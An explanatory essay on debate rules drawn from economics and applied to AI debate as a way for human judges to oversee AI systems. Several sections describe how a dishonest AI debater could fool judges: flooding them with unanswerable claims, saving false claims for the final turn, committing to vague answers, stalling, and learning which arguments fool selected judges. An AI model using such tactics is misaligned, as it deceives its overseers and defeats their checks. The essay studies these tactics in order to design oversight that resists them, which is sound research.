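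### The best rules for a very short debate

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the rules that would let a judge learn most from a debate with only two arguments. In their model, each of five facts is equally likely to favour Alice or Bob, and the judge wants to rule for whoever has more facts in their favour. Alice and Bob both know all five facts, but each can show only those that help their own side, and neither can fake them.

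If Alice shows one fact and Bob answers with another, a judge who takes the evidence at face value sees one point for each side in 30 of the 32 possible cases. She has to guess in those cases, so she gets 15 wrong on average. With the following rule, she gets three wrong, the fewest possible in a debate of this form.

| Fact Alice shows | Bob wins if he shows | Bob loses if he shows |
|---|---|---|
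| 1 | 2 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 1 or 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 or 5 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 1 or 3 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

Suppose Alice shows fact 1 and Bob answers with fact 3. The judge looks at the first row and rules for Alice. The rule works because Bob would have shown fact 2 if it had favoured him, so facts 1 and 2 must both favour Alice. In their later note *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein point out that four cases are then possible, and Alice deserves to win in three of them. A judge who worked this out would reach the same verdict, so she has no reason to break the rule, but she can follow it without doing this reasoning.

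Judges who rely on their own inferences can do worse, even if those inferences are correct. In another equilibrium of the same debate, Alice shows the first fact in her favour and Bob shows the next one in his. The judge correctly assumes that any fact a debater skipped favours the other side, but she still gets seven cases wrong.

People seem to apply such rules without being told to. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 62 students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent had shown that it had got worse in Amsterdam, and the students could reply with one city where it had improved. Although distance is irrelevant to the question, 78 percent chose Brussels over Cairo, Manila and Mexico City. A rule that groups cities by region is easy to remember, but it can be less accurate. If a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far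 Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region, the judge again gets seven cases wrong.

A different rule eliminates the mistakes. Alice names three facts that she says favour her, without proving any of them. Bob wins if he can show that one of them favours him; otherwise, the judge rules for Alice. The judge checks at most one fact.

The burden of proof can also fall on a speaker who has no opponent. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), a job applicant says he did well in two earlier jobs, and the employer has time to call only one of his former bosses. If she chooses which one by tossing a coin, an honest applicant always passes, and one who lied about a single job is caught half the time. If the applicant knew which boss she would call, he could safely lie about the other job.

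This rule limits her mistakes. If a share δ of applicants deserve the job, rejecting everyone is wrong with probability δ. Tossing a coin is wrong about at most half of the rest, or (1 − δ)/2 of all applicants. The smaller of these two error rates is never more than a third.

A fixed standard can work better than the coin rule. Suppose the score in each job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer wants a total of at least 1. The coin rule is wrong a quarter of the time. If she instead requires proof of a score of at least 2/3 in one job, she is wrong a sixth of the time, and no other rule does better.

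### Rules that are simple for the players

Most economic research on simple rules concerns participants in auctions, markets and votes, who may not see what is best for them. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes three things that make this hard to see. A participant may have to consider many possible moves by others, plan her own later moves, or work out what others believe.

The first difficulty explains why people bid badly in some auctions. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. In both, the best strategy is to go as high as the object is worth to you and no higher. But in an experiment Li describes, the final price matched the theory in 76 percent of ascending auctions and at most 20 percent of sealed-bid ones.

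Someone who values the object at $40 can see that she loses nothing by staying in an ascending auction at $30, because she can leave before the price passes $40. To see that a sealed bid of $50 would be a mistake, she has to compare the results for every bid others might have made.

Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, address the second difficulty. If White can force a win in chess, the winning strategy is best whatever Black does, but it isn't simple. They therefore classify games by how many moves a player has to plan ahead for herself. In an ascending auction she only needs to plan one move ahead, and when a shop posts a price she doesn't need to plan ahead at all.

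The third difficulty is closest to the depth of reasoning that guessing games measure. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2019) compares two ways for a buyer and a seller to trade. In one, a double auction, both name a price at the same time. The seller wants to ask for slightly less than the buyer will offer, but the buyer's offer depends on what he expects her to ask, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to offer, and so on.

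In the alternative, the seller names a price below a fixed cap and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer does not have to think about the seller. The seller only needs an opinion about how much the object is worth to the buyer, and confidence that the buyer will accept a good price. Börgers and Li call rules strategically simple if nobody needs beliefs about other people's beliefs to choose well.

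*Level-k Mechanism Design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2019) shows that exploiting shallow reasoning hardly expands what a designer can achieve if the rules have to produce the intended result for every mixture of levels from 1 up to some maximum. Any such result must also be possible in an ordinary equilibrium where telling the truth is a best response to others who tell the truth. The maximum level makes no difference as long as it is at least 2. Relying on particular levels is very risky. One auction in the paper can raise as much money as the seller likes when both bidders reason at odd levels, but otherwise raises nothing.

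### When the judge is the limited party

In AI debate, the players are AI systems that can often reason further than the judge, so making their choices easy is less important than it is in an auction for people. In an American auction of radio spectrum, for example, each television station was offered a falling price and only had to decide when to quit. To decide which stations could give up their frequencies, software had to solve a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million possible conflicts, which the stations didn't need to understand. In a debate, the judge does the software's job, so she has to be able to apply the rules, even if the debaters can cope with more complicated ones.

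The economic results still help assess whether a judge can apply a rule using only the transcript, and whether her verdicts remain accurate when debaters know the rule and try to exploit it. If she has to interpret a silence herself, Börgers and Li's standard suggests that she should need to know only what the debaters want and know, not what they expect her to think.

Rules that depend on confusing the speaker would probably fail this test. Conradie and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Glazer and Rubinstein in which a listener publishes rules that a speaker's answers to three yes-or-no questions must satisfy. A speaker whose true answers are no, no, yes breaks only the rule that anyone who answers no to the first two must also answer no to the third. He can see from the rule that he can lie successfully by changing his third answer to no. A speaker whose true answers are yes, yes,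 no also breaks a rule, but changing his answer to satisfy it breaks another, so he fails if he looks only one change ahead. An AI debater could try all eight combinations and find one that the listener accepts.

Li and Dworczak (2024) prove in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* that a designer can sometimes do better with complicated rules, no matter how the confused participants behave. This is a weak argument for complexity in AI debate, because the judge is likely to be more confused than the debaters.

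### Unanswered claims count as conceded

A judge who follows this rule no longer has to ask whether an opponent would have challenged a false claim. She accepts whatever nobody disputes, as in the game where Alice names three facts. Her verdict then depends heavily on the opponent. Suppose Bob can prove each fact in his favour only half the time. When two facts favour Alice, she names those two and a false one, and Bob fails to expose the false one half the time. Over the 32 cases, the judge makes 6.4 mistakes on average instead of none.

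A debater can exploit the rule by making more claims than the opponent can answer. If Alice makes 20 and Bob has room to answer 12, the other eight stand, and she can make her false claims the ones that take longest to refute. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debaters lose credit for arguments they leave unanswered, whereas in AI debate refuting one argument is meant to be enough.

The two rules can work together if a refutation takes priority over a concession. Unanswered claims would stand, but a debater would lose if any one of their claims was refuted, so each extra claim would give the opponent another chance to win. This would also penalize honest debaters who make mistakes. If each claim has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a debater who makes 20 independent claims has a 33 percent chance of making at least one error. A limit of three claims would reduce that chance to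 6 percent.

For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its stated confidence is too high. This protects debaters who are honest about their uncertainty, but the judge then has to decide whether a stated confidence of 70 percent was too high, which is harder than checking a fact.

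A rule that lets one objection decide a debate may also favour the side that opposes change. In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler models debates over several issues and finds that arguments against an option are more effective than arguments for it. The status quo can even win on arguments that also count against it. Debate designers could reduce this problem by asking which of two options is better, instead of whether to adopt one of them.

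### Claims about motives are disregarded

Under this rule, the judge ignores remarks such as Alice's claim that Bob avoids discussing cost because he expects her reply. Alice may still point out that Bob hasn't discussed cost and give the price herself, since the judge can check both.

The rule discards some useful evidence. If Bob has avoided the same question four times, he probably has something to hide, but an honest Alice can no longer say so. She can only list the four occasions and try to answer the question herself, which doesn't help if only Bob has the information. A dishonest debater can exploit this by evading questions that its opponent cannot investigate.

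Debaters can also disguise remarks about motives as facts. "Bob changed his argument after reading mine" describes the transcript, but the judge will probably take it as an accusation. She may not be able to ignore such a remark once she has read it. A person or another AI system could remove these remarks before she sees them, but could also remove a legitimate objection.

The rule also conflicts with Irving and colleagues' suggestion that judges punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it, even if the exposure does not settle the original question. Deciding whether a debater meant to mislead requires the reasoning that the rule is supposed to remove. The judge could instead ask whether the missing context changes what the statement seems to prove. She would then treat honest slips and deliberate tricks alike, but she would not have to work out what the debater intended.

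### Answers are fixed in advance

If a debater can change its answer, the judge has to remember each version and decide whether the change was an honest correction or a way to avoid a good objection. Requiring debaters to commit to an answer at the start prevents them from adapting it to the opponent's evidence.

Irving and colleagues tested advance commitment in their experiment with handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of images on which the honest player won.

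| Pixels revealed | First player | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helped most when the judge had the least evidence. It raised the honest player's average by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. The test was hard on the honest player because a search program played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the image counted as a win for the liar if the liar won any of those games.

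However, commitment also made the judge's task easier. The judge only had to compare the two digits the players had named, whereas without commitment it chose from all ten, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. We cannot tell how much of the improvement came from holding the liar to one answer and how much came from narrowing the choice.

The judge was an image classifier that could not think about the players' motives, so the experiment shows that commitment can help a judge that does no strategic reasoning. People might benefit less, because they can notice when a debater changes its story and become suspicious. Or they might benefit more, if they would otherwise lose track of what each side had said.

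The lies that still succeeded tended to involve digits that looked like the true one. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. If the rules had allowed it, an honest player could have disproved an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have a line. Commitment works poorly if the other rules stop the honest player from showing what is wrong with the lie.

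In a debate in ordinary language, a liar could also commit to something vague. "Somewhere warm" is harder to refute than "Bali", and the liar can decide later whether it meant Bali or Hawaii. Judges could reject answers that no fact could disprove, although recognising them takes some skill. Commitment also prevents honest corrections. If both debaters realise halfway through that their answers are wrong, the judge should be able to rule that both are wrong, or she will have to reward one of them for a wrong answer.

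### The number of rounds is fixed

Judges who can end a debate whenever they like have to predict whether another reply would change their minds, and in the trials they often stopped too soon. With a fixed number of rounds, they don't have to make that prediction.

When a debate has a fixed end, speaking last is an advantage. In the digit experiment, the honest player did better when the liar went first, and the gap was much larger without commitment. With four pixels, it was 17.4 percentage points without commitment and 2.9 with it. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player always has an advantage in this game. In an ordinary debate, a liar who speaks last can save a false claim for the final turn, and the claim will stand if unanswered claims count as conceded.

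One remedy is to ban new claims in the final turn, but then the judge has to decide whether a claim is new or only a fuller version of an old one. Another is to have both debaters write their last statements at the same time. In Glazer and Rubinstein's game, however, the best rule for simultaneous arguments gets five cases wrong, compared with three when Bob can respond to Alice.

A losing debater can also stall until the debate ends. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about who will win a long game, with the debate limited to 100 moves. If the losing player can hold out for more than 100 moves, it can truthfully say that the debate is too short to settle the question. They recommend rewarding a debater for admitting ignorance only if it can defend that admission against an opponent who tries to settle the question in time. Designers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often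 that debate became useless, but they might not notice when a debater does so on a particular question that a better opponent could have settled.

### Panels and the selection of judges

Irving and colleagues propose a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one possible remedy for biased judging. A panel might also help when a single judge could miss a step in the reasoning, but that depends on how many people can reason to the required depth.

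Suppose that each judge reaches it independently with probability p, and that everyone who falls short is fooled. A majority of three is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that all three judges are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. In the cognitive hierarchy model with an average of 1.5 steps, 44 percent of people reason at level 2 or higher and 78 percent at level 1 or higher.

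| Judges on the panel | 44% reach the required depth | 78% reach the required depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 78% |
| 3 | 41% | 87% |
| 5 | 39% | 92% |
| 9 | 36% | 97% |

When fewer than half of the judges reach the required depth, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A rule that lowered the required depth from level 2 to level 1 would improve accuracy more than any number of extra judges, and would also make extra judges helpful.

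The assumption that all the other judges are fooled is pessimistic. If these judges guess at random instead, a single judge is right 72 percent of the time and a panel of three is right 81 percent of the time. A panel does better than a single judge once slightly more than a tenth of these judges are right. A careful liar could keep the share below that by choosing arguments that mislead nearly everyone who takes them at face value.

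Panels also do little to correct a bad rule. If every judge treats unanswered claims as conceded, and the opponent fails to answer a false one, the whole panel will accept it. Three judges without the rule might have disagreed, which would have warned the designers that something was wrong.

Designers could instead choose better judges. Irving and colleagues cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how far people let prior beliefs affect their judgement of an argument. They suggest giving more weight to people who judge well, and identifying them with separate tests or by comparing their verdicts with stronger evidence, such as a majority vote. Using a majority vote could backfire here, because when only 44 percent of judges see through the liar, the people who agree with the majority will mostly be those the liar has fooled.

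A test that uses debates with known answers would avoid this problem. Suppose 80 percent of the judges who reach the required depth pass the test, and 30 percent of the others do. Of every 100 candidates, about 35 pass because they can follow the reasoning, and 17 pass even though they can't follow it. The share of judges who reach the required depth therefore rises from 44 percent of all candidates to 68 percent of those who pass, and a panel of three would be right 75 percent of the time instead of 41.

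This would mean rejecting almost half the candidates, and the gain might not last. AI debaters that train against a small group of selected judges could learn which arguments still fool those judges. The designers would then need to create new test debates that include those arguments and retest the judges whenever the debaters improved.
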